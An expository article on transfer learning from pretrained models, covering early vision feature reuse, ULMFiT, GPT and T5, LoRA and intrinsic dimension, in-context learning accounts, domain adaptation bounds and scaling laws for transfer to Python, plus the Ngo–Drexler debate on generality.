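# Transfer learning from pretrained models as a route to AI systems that can do new, hard tasks

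## What transfer learning is and why it matters for new tasks

Transfer learning is the practice of training a machine-learning model on one task or body of data and then reusing it for another. The older approach is to build a separate system for each task. Engineers choose a design that suits the task, collect examples, and train a model from scratch. For example, a law firm that wants software to sort contracts by type could label a hundred thousand contracts and train a classifier on those alone. With transfer learning, it could instead take a model already trained on a large part of the public web and adapt it using a few hundred labelled contracts, relying on what the model already encodes about language to make up for the smaller number of examples.

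Transfer learning matters most for tasks where building and training a model from scratch is impractical. Some tasks have few examples, or examples that take months and a lot of money to produce. For others, nobody knows how to design a purpose-built model. A model may still learn these tasks if skill carries over from tasks with plenty of data. Otherwise, people must collect a dataset and invent a design for each new task.

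*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) states the aim of transfer learning in very general terms: given a fixed source task and any different target task, improve performance on the target. This doesn't specify how different the two tasks can be, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### The main terms

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from broad data such as web text, usually by predicting the next piece of it. For example, it learns that "rent" is likely to follow "the tenant shall pay the". Training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside a neural network. *Transfer* occurs when earlier training on other data or tasks helps a model learn a task better or faster. If a web-trained model needs three hundred labelled contracts to reach an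 accuracy that a fresh model reaches with thirty thousand, the difference is due to transfer. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained weights further on a smaller set of examples of the target task, such as the three hundred labelled contracts.

With *in-context learning*, the user puts an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model does the task from those without any change to its weights. For example, the prompt might give three contracts labeled by type, followed by a fourth with the type left blank.

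In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model tries a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model writes programs, a computer tests them, and training strengthens whatever led to the programs that passed. RL is easiest on *verifiable tasks*, whose results anyone can check quickly and reliably, such as algebra problems with known answers. Advice on whether to enter a new market is hard to score because the outcome arrives years later and has many other causes. *Post-training* is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and RL. For example, post-training can turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

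### From image features to prompts

Transfer from deep networks first succeeded in computer vision. Researchers had spent years designing features by hand, which are numerical descriptions of an image that a classifier can use. Deep networks could learn their own features, but only from a great many labelled images. With few images, they overfitted, meaning that they fitted the training images but failed on new ones. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) addressed this by training a network on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. They then froze its weights and passed the outputs of its late layers to a simple classifier for a different task. With 30 training images per category, they reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, a test of recognising everyday categories of object. A leading earlier method that combined five kinds of hand-engineered feature had reached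 84.3%, and a two-layer network without ImageNet training had reached 65.5%.

A year later, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tried the same method on a series of tasks increasingly different from the original one. They used OverFeat, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. They ran each new image through the network, took 4,096 numbers from one layer, and trained a linear classifier on only those numbers.

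| Task | Best rival without reused network features | Reused features, plain | Reused features, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (20 kinds) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes (67 kinds) | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species (200) | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species (102) | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The scores are mean average precision for the first task and mean accuracy in per cent for the others. On indoor scenes, the competing method was a pipeline whose part detectors took weeks to select and train. Simply reusing the pretrained features scored lower than the specialized methods on three of the four tasks. Reuse overtook them only after Razavian and colleagues added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features, steps that are not specific to any of the tasks. The top score on birds, 65.0%, went to a hybrid that combined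 reused features with a method designed to align the bird's pose. Task-specific methods therefore still improved results in 2014, though much less than they had before.

Transfer learning took longer to develop for language. Before 2018, developers usually transferred only word vectors, which amount to a network's first layer, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. In 2015, researchers tried fine-tuning a whole language model, but it overfitted with 10,000 labelled examples and needed millions of documents from the target domain to do well. Howard and Ruder thought the idea was sound but the training technique was at fault, because careless fine-tuning erased what the model had learned in pretraining, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

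ULMFiT trains a text classifier in three stages. It pretrains a model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles (103 million words), continues training it on text from the target task, and then trains it to classify, unfreezing its layers one at a time from the top. Using the same architecture for every dataset, ULMFiT cut errors by 18–24% on most of six text-classification datasets. On IMDb film reviews, the error rate fell from 5.9% to 4.6%, and training with 100 labelled reviews matched training from scratch with at least ten times as many.

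OpenAI's first GPT model followed in June 2018, with the paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. The model had 117 million weights and used the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later large language models. OpenAI pretrained it on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it for each task with minimal changes to the architecture. It beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve benchmarks (standard tests with published scores), often against systems that other teams had designed for that one kind of problem. It gained 8.9 percentage points on choosing the right ending for a short story and 5.7 on reading-comprehension questions from school exams.

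These models still needed new parts for each task, such as an extra output layer to turn the network's numbers into a choice among labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) removed this need by treating every problem as text in, text out. For translation, they gave their model, T5, the words "translate English to German: That is good." and trained it to produce "Das ist gut." For classification, they trained it to write the name of the label. They could then use the same model design, training objective and procedure for translation, summarisation, question answering and other tasks. They pretrained on about 750 GB of cleaned web text and scaled the model up to 11 billion weights, which gave the best results of the time on many benchmarks. The pretraining text was only in English, so T5 had to learn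 to write German, French and Romanian during later training.

Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, observed that fine-tuning still required thousands or tens of thousands of examples per task, while a person can usually do a new language task after seeing a few examples or a simple instruction. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, without fine-tuning, and gave it all its information about each task in the prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls such tests zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot, depending on whether the prompt contains no worked examples, one, or a few. GPT-3 did well at translation and question answering, and could do three-digit arithmetic or use a newly coined word in a sentence. It sometimes came close to the best fine-tuned systems, but it struggled on other datasets. Few-shot scores rose faster with model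 size than zero-shot or one-shot scores did, which suggested that larger models were better at learning from the prompt.

In seven years, what was needed to get a model to do a new task had shrunk from a dataset and a model design to a paragraph of instructions. But nearly all of these tasks were short and had an agreed right answer, and most had benchmarks because somebody had already collected thousands of examples. Since people could already train models directly for such tasks, this progress is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can train for directly.

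### Whether transfer can reach jobs with little data

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made that second kind of task central in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks.) In what Ngo called the task-based approach, a system does well at many tasks because its developers have optimised it for each of them, as with programs that play Go or StarCraft. He compared this to electricity, a general technology for which engineers must still design every application. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific training by generalising from earlier experience. His examples of this approach were GPT-2 and GPT-3.

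He meant these as ends of a spectrum, since the answer depends on how one divides up tasks. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained by playing against itself and then played humans, whose style is different. One could count playing humans as part of the same task or as a small generalisation.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. His example of a job it would not automate was chief executive. Setting a company's direction, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches all depend on the industry, the firm's size and culture, its competitors and its government, and on how these will change over decades. Developers cannot simulate all of that to generate training data, as they can for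 a board game. They also cannot collect enough real data, because there are few chief executives and reinforcement learning often takes billions of training steps for far simpler tasks.

People nevertheless do the job, although hardly anything in human evolution or childhood resembled it. They reuse abilities they acquired elsewhere, such as abstraction, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Ngo concluded that the way to build a superhuman chief executive is to train a system on other tasks that are rich in data, and possibly very unlike the job, so that it acquires general skills in planning and learning and can then adapt quickly. He allowed that a "herculean" effort at direct training might also succeed, but he expected generalisation to succeed much sooner.

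The lack of data for direct training seems hard to dispute. The claim that skills will transfer is less certain because it rests on one precedent, humans. That precedent is weaker than it looks, since a new chief executive has usually spent decades working in companies, much of that time making smaller versions of the same decisions. Ngo addressed a different worry, that general intelligence might depend on some special feature of the ancestral environment or the brain, and replied that developers could recreate most such features artificially. His example of a data-rich source was an agent that follows instructions in a simulated world. Web text may be a better source because it includes a great deal by and about people who run companies, which makes the new task closer to the training data.

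K. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, had set out a rival expectation the year before in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that broad competence would come from many task-focused systems working together, which he called comprehensive AI services. He wrote of the AI of the time, "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He compared his proposal to a large organisation, where different people learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel. Each body of knowledge depends little on the others, and a firm would gain little from merging the daily work of all three. Drexler expected the same to hold for machines, with diminishing returns from trying to make a single system generalise across all human knowledge.

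In Drexler's scheme, one of the services would be developing new services, so a request that no existing system can handle would go to a system that builds one that can. He had no objection to broad training, and thought a translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of history or chemistry while only translating. He doubted that anyone would need to replace a chief executive with an AI system, because a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options, and senior people would probably prefer to keep the choice.

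Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, replied that many complex tasks cannot easily be divided among separate services. To write the reply, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had built up from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how services would split that work. He added that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need those faculties, it is probably more efficient to put them in one system, and even more so if that system can learn new tasks without retraining. Ngo was still broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them.

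One piece of Drexler's evidence is consistent with both his view and Ngo's. In a 2017 translation network, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small subnetworks. The experts came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them roles, which Drexler took as a sign that division of labour arises naturally in machine learning. But the developers had trained the network as a single system, and Ngo had objected only to modules whose roles humans must specify or understand.

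By 2023 Drexler accepted that large language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened part of his argument by combining such varied abilities in a single system. He added that developers then specialise these systems with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts. The two positions are therefore closer than they were in 2019. Both now allow for a broad pretrained base, but they differ on how much more work each new task requires. One question is how much task-specific invention transfer removes. A general model might need only a description of the task, or people might still have to supply the data, the scoring rule and the surrounding software, which could take almost as much work as developing a purpose-built system.

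The other question is whether transfer extends to long, economically valuable work. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described generality as coping with a wide range of environments, learning a task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He thought these abilities belonged together because each requires a system to go beyond memorised rules of thumb and get more out of limited information. If he is right, progress on handling varied environments and learning from few examples should also make long tasks achievable. The results from ImageNet features to GPT-3 cannot settle this, because a person could do almost any item in those benchmarks within minutes, while a chief executive may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

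## How a pretrained model is adapted to a new task

### What next-token prediction leaves in the network

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. From the last vector, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

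$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

which grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

Suppose the training text includes "Either party may end this Agreement by giving thirty days' written notice." A model can predict the word "notice" from common phrases alone, but the next sentence depends on the kind of clause. Contracts often turn to unpaid fees or the return of property after a termination clause, whereas a confidentiality clause is more likely to be followed by exceptions for information that is already public. A model that can tell these clauses apart will therefore predict the following sentences better. Training strengthens weights that help distinguish them because better predictions lower the loss, even though nobody has labelled the clauses.

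Suppose a law firm wants to sort clauses into five types. It can run each clause through the network, take the final vector, and multiply it by a 5 × 12,288 table of new weights to get one score per type. The firm has to train only those 61,440 weights from scratch. If the network already puts termination clauses and confidentiality clauses in different regions of the vector space, a few labelled clauses can be enough to locate the boundary. If the firm also wants to pick out the clauses that one partner insists on reviewing, pretraining on web text would not have taught the network to separate those from the rest, so it would have to learn the distinction entirely from the firm's own examples.

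### Ways of adapting the model

In full fine-tuning, the firm supplies clauses paired with their correct labels. Training uses the same loss as before, now applied to the label given the clause, and every weight can change. For a large model, this takes a lot of memory and storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3 this way needs 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, because training has to store gradients and running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. Each task then needs its own 350-gigabyte copy of the model.

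Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. An attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 × 12,288, so it has 150,994,944 weights. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ have 49,152 weights each, or 98,304 together, which is 1,536 times fewer. But $BA$ can then change the layer's output in only four independent directions. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered pretrained model. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

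Hu and colleagues adapted two such matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, which meant training about 19 million weights at rank 4. This reduced the training memory to 350 gigabytes and the file for each task to about 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions, including the shared model, would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

The savings come with little or no loss of accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, and MultiNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

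| How GPT-3 was adapted | Weights trained | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| LoRA, higher rank | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 |
| Six examples in the prompt | None | Not tested | 40.6 |

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which tested newer Llama and Qwen models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size that developers typically use in post-training, but fell behind when a dataset held more information than the adapter could store. LoRA also worked better in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, where Hu and colleagues had put it, even with about the same number of trained weights. It reduces computation much less than it reduces memory use, because the text still has to pass through the whole network. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes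 $3N^2$ multiplications per token and LoRA takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$, or slightly more than two thirds as many.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores on the target task are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices from the two methods and found very different structure in them, so the models could behave differently on other tasks.

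Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of request at once. Each training example pairs an instruction, such as "Label this clause by type" or "Summarise this email", with a good response. Developers can train all the weights or only an adapter. After they do this once, users can ask for tasks that were not among the examples. The main expense is collecting good responses, though a small number can be enough. In a 2023 experiment, Zhou and colleagues used only 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained model into one that followed instructions well. Reinforcement learning can also adapt a model, using scores for the model's responses instead of example responses.

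With in-context learning, the firm's labelled clauses go in the prompt, and they change only the vectors that the network computes while reading it. This is the easiest way to try a new task, but the network has to process the examples again with each request unless the software stores the results, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. With GPT-3, it was also much less accurate than fine-tuning. Given six examples, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MultiNLI, where guessing among the three answers gives about 33%. On RTE, a similar but smaller test, it scored 69.0% from a prompt and 85.4% after fine-tuning. Instruction tuning narrows this gap by training a model in advance to use what is in the prompt.

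### Why so little change can be enough

A model with hundreds of millions of weights and a few thousand labelled examples ought to overfit. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the reason by measuring how many numbers fine-tuning really needs to adjust. They wrote the weights of the adapted model as

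$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d).$$

Here $\theta_0^D$ is the $D$ pretrained weights, and $\theta^d$ is a much shorter list of $d$ trainable numbers. $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads those $d$ numbers across all $D$ weights, so training can move the model only within a random $d$-dimensional slice of weight space. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%.

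They tested this on MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences labeled by whether they mean the same thing, and on QQP, which has about 363,000 pairs of questions labeled the same way. For each model and dataset, they varied $d$, the count of trainable numbers, over 100 values between 10 and 10,000 and tried four learning rates at each value. RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, needed only 207 trainable numbers for MRPC and 774 for QQP. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. These figures come from a version of the method that uses some of the $d$ numbers to scale each layer separately.

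In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost always hit a given plane but almost never hit another line. For a random slice to meet a target reliably, their dimensions must add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. If a random 207-dimensional slice of a model's parameter space usually contains a good solution, then good solutions must extend in nearly all of the other 355 million dimensions. Fine-tuning can therefore end at an enormous number of good solutions, many of them close to where it starts.

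To see whether pretraining was responsible, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining. Harder tasks had higher intrinsic dimensions throughout. Across many published models, larger ones generally had lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC. The researchers concluded that pretraining works like compression, in that the more a model already encodes about language, the shorter the description of a new language task can be.

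The figure of 207 trained numbers looks better than it is because the threshold is only 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large reaches about 91% on MRPC with full fine-tuning, so it needs only about 82% to meet the threshold, and always answering "same meaning" is right about two thirds of the time. But random projection is a crude way to choose which directions to train, so the true minimum is probably lower than 207.

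Hu and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing a trained LoRA update with the frozen matrix it modified in GPT-3's 48th layer. The update overlapped with the matrix much more than a random one would, but mostly in directions to which the matrix gave little weight, and it amplified those about 21 times. The update therefore seemed to strengthen features that the model had learned in pretraining but not emphasised. They expected updates of small rank to fail on some tasks, such as those in a language not used for pretraining.

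The idea that later training mostly brings out what pretraining has already taught is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics objected that nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on the length of the shortest program that does the task when it has access to the model:

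$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score and $\theta$ the model's weights. The length of program $P$ includes its prompt, fine-tuning data or adapter weights, but not standard software libraries, so all three can be compared on one scale. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds on it.

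One program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the three unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Another, of 499 bytes, raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training on selected examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

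As critics argued, the last few points of performance can require a large program. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. For models that their developers had already post-trained, increasing the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, the post-training data included training examples for both benchmarks in this comparison, so some of the information may have moved from the program into the weights.

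In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, in a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights. These numbers control how the update mixes directions that each weight matrix already contains. The model reached about 91% on GSM8K, as it did with full training. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Results on harder problems are more informative. Across six maths benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with all the weights, so training the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full training.

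They got these results with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83% on GSM8K. They suggest the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to perform as well, and barely improved with fewer than five. When a tiny update is enough, the task may therefore not have been very new to the model.

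Finding a small update can also take many examples. The 774 numbers for QQP were learned from a dataset of 363,000 question pairs. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 GSM8K problems, and their model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, for 90,000 attempts in all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count the length of the finished program but not the search that produced it. When a task has only a handful of examples, finding the right update may be the hard part, even if the update is only 26 bytes long.

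### What happens during in-context learning

In-context learning is harder to explain, since the weights stay fixed. One account, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, is that the model infers which task the prompt calls for. In the notation of *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026), the prediction for a new input $x$ after a set of examples $\mathcal{D}$ resembles

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

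This time $\theta$ stands for a possible task. The model behaves as if it averaged the answers for every possible task, weighting each by how well that task fits the examples. Suppose a prompt contains three labelled clauses, and the labels could indicate either the type of clause or the party it favours. If the two readings start out equally likely and each example fits the clause-type reading three times as well as the other, then after three examples the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of clause type, a probability of about 96%.

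A 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues supports this account. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. Random labels cannot teach the right answers, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible labels and the format.

The other account is that the network carries out a learning procedure while it reads the prompt, inside a single forward pass. Earlier theoretical work had shown that suitably built transformers can implement gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, in this way. *Learning without training* (2025) contains an exact result for a simplified linear model. Reading the examples has the same effect on the output as taking one step of gradient descent on them:

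$$\omega_1 = \omega_0 - \eta \sum_i (\omega_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

For example, take the rule "double the number", with two examples in the prompt, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. If the initial weight $\omega_0$ is 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the sum is −10 and the new weight is 1. Given the input 3, the model would answer 3. Without the examples it would have answered 0, and the correct answer is 6. The model has learned part of the rule without changing any stored weight. This proves that attention can learn this way in a simple case, but not that a large language model does so on legal clauses.

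The two accounts are compatible, since the first describes what the model computes and the second describes how it might do so. For new tasks, it matters more whether a prompt can only select a task learned in pretraining or can also teach a new one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of behaviour in small transformers trained on mixtures of artificial tasks. A combination of two strategies closely predicted the models' outputs. One treats the prompt as an instance of a task from training. The other works out a rule from the wider family of tasks, so it also handles tasks absent from training. Models trained on more varied tasks kept the general strategy for longer before shifting towards memorised tasks.

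If the same is true of large models, broad pretraining data should help with unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones. GPT-3's ability to use a newly coined word is consistent with this, since it could only have learned the word's meaning from the prompt. But web text contains many definitions followed by examples of use, so the form of the task was familiar even though the word was new.

### When transfer can work at all

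All of these methods rely on the earlier training having something in common with the new task. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made this condition precise for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Their *source* domain is where labelled training data is plentiful, and their *target* domain is where the classifier will have to work. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then applied to a new user's. For any classifier $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$,

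$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the error rate on the target, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the source. The middle term measures how different the source and target inputs are for these classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is half the distance $d$. In practice, researchers can approximate a distance like this by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the distance.

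The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Suppose a firm trains a classifier to detect termination clauses in employment contracts and then uses it on leases. With a source error of 5%, a middle term of 10% and a $\lambda$ of 4%, the error on leases is at most 19%. Now suppose the lease department labels a clause about ending the lease early as a "break clause", while the employment lawyers label the same wording as termination. No single classifier can satisfy both departments, so $\lambda$ is large, and training on employment contracts alone cannot be relied on, however accurate the classifier is on those contracts.

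One way to reduce the middle term is to train the network so that its features don't reveal which domain an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making the inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source holds no information about them. Doing so can also remove differences that the task needs.

Labelled target examples help more directly. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training a classifier to minimize a weighted sum of errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the target error and $1-\alpha$ on the source error. The gap between this mixed error and the true target error is at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda)$. The gap shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, but the classifier then depends on the target examples alone, which may be few. Fine-tuning involves a similar trade-off, although it first uses the source data to set the model's starting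 weights and then trains on the target data.

For large models, the bound is too loose to predict anything. Breitholtz and Johansson identified three reasons in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023). First, nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels, which are unavailable in unsupervised adaptation. Second, computing the distance requires a search over all pairs of classifiers, which is infeasible for neural networks. Third, estimating the distance from a finite sample requires a correction that grows with the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different labellings a class of classifiers can produce. For neural networks, the VC dimension rises with the number of weights. Even if GPT-3's VC dimension were equal to its 175 billion weights, the correction would stay above 100% until the sample exceeded a hundred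 trillion unlabelled documents.

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They then tested four of the bounds on small image networks, using handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under conditions chosen to favour the theory. At first, all four allowed an error rate above 100%, which is no guarantee. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation.

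The theory also fits language models poorly, since a model is pretrained to predict text but may then be adapted to a different kind of task, such as classifying clauses. The bound is an upper limit, so a large value does not show that transfer will fail. $\lambda$ is the most useful part of the bound because it separates two kinds of unfamiliar task. If the inputs are unusual but the same rule still gives the right answers, broader pretraining data can help. If the right answers depend on a rule that conflicts with the source or never appears in it, someone has to supply that rule.

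Bounds based on the size of the update may give more useful guarantees for large models. Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that a bound can depend on the intrinsic dimension rather than the total number of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, using the adapter design of Morris and colleagues to compress what training adds into very few numbers. These bounds limit the error on new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. They do not cover a different kind of task, for which $\lambda$ is unknown until someone collects labelled examples.

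## How much task data pretraining saves

Theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how many examples a pretrained model will need for a new task, but researchers can measure the saving directly. They train one network on the task alone and another with the same architecture on the task after pretraining, then compare how much task data each needs to reach the same loss. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) reports this comparison for models learning to predict Python code.

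### From English text to Python

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" compares three groups of transformers. The first was trained only on Python. The second was pretrained on text from a 24-billion-character collection of English web pages, Wikipedia articles and books, then fine-tuned on Python. The third was pretrained on an equal mix of English and code in other languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, before the same fine-tuning. Model size and the amount of Python were both varied over about four orders of magnitude, and each run was stopped when more training no longer helped.

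With a fixed amount of Python data, the models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size because they had too little data. The pretrained models kept improving as they got larger.

Hernandez and colleagues defined the *effective data transferred*, $D_T$, as the extra Python that a model of the same size would need, if trained from scratch, to match the pretrained model's loss. If a pretrained model reaches some loss after fine-tuning on 1 million characters of Python, and a same-sized model trained from scratch needs 51 million characters to match it, then $D_T$ is 50 million characters.

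When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the experimental results.

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
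| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For example, a model with 40 million weights might be pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, or about 10,000 short lines. Raising 300,000 to the power 0.18 gives 9.7, and raising 40 million to the power 0.38 gives 774. Multiplying both by 19,000 gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters. Pretraining therefore replaced about 475 times as much Python as the model was fine-tuned on.

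Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 for this model off their measured curve. The formula is a smooth fit to runs of very different sizes, so it can be off by a factor of two for any one run. It is better for estimating orders of magnitude than for planning a particular project.

With the second row of coefficients, $D_T$ rises to about 550 million characters, roughly 1,800 times the fine-tuning data. In this example, replacing half of the English with other programming languages made pretraining worth about four times as much fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues had expected related code to help more, and concluded that training on the target data itself is best where possible.

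Some of this apparent transfer could have been direct practice, since web text contains a little Python. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text, about as much as the text would already have needed to contain to explain the larger models' performance without any transfer. If the text had contained that much, the addition should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data rose 4.5-fold, so Python already in the text could explain only a minority of the effect.

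### Why the saving shrinks as task data grows

Dividing $D_T$ by $D_F$ gives the approximate factor by which pretraining multiplies the task data:

$$\frac{D_T}{D_F} = \frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{(D_F)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

For the 40-million-weight model, this factor is about 3,100 with 30,000 characters of Python, 475 with 300,000 and 72 with 3 million. It falls 6.6-fold with each tenfold increase in Python because $D_T$ grows only by $10^{0.18}$, or about 1.5 times. Pretraining can be thought of as a head start whose size depends only slightly on how much Python comes later. A head start worth 100 million characters helps a great deal when there are 30,000 characters of Python, but very little when there are 10 billion.

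The exponents also let us compare using a larger model with collecting more data. Using a model with ten times as many weights multiplies $D_T$ by about 2.4 ($10^{0.38}$), and collecting a hundred times as much Python multiplies it by about 2.3 ($100^{0.18}$). When data is the bottleneck, the loss depends almost entirely on the effective amount of data, so the two changes should improve the model about equally. Someone with few examples may therefore do better to fine-tune a larger model than to spend years collecting more examples.

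The amount of Python data needed to match the effect of a larger model depends on the pretraining data. With the mix of English and code, increasing transfer as much as a tenfold larger model does would take about 9,000 times as much Python. The exponent for model size is the same as before, but $\alpha$, the exponent for the amount of Python, is smaller because extra Python increases transfer less when the model has already seen similar code.

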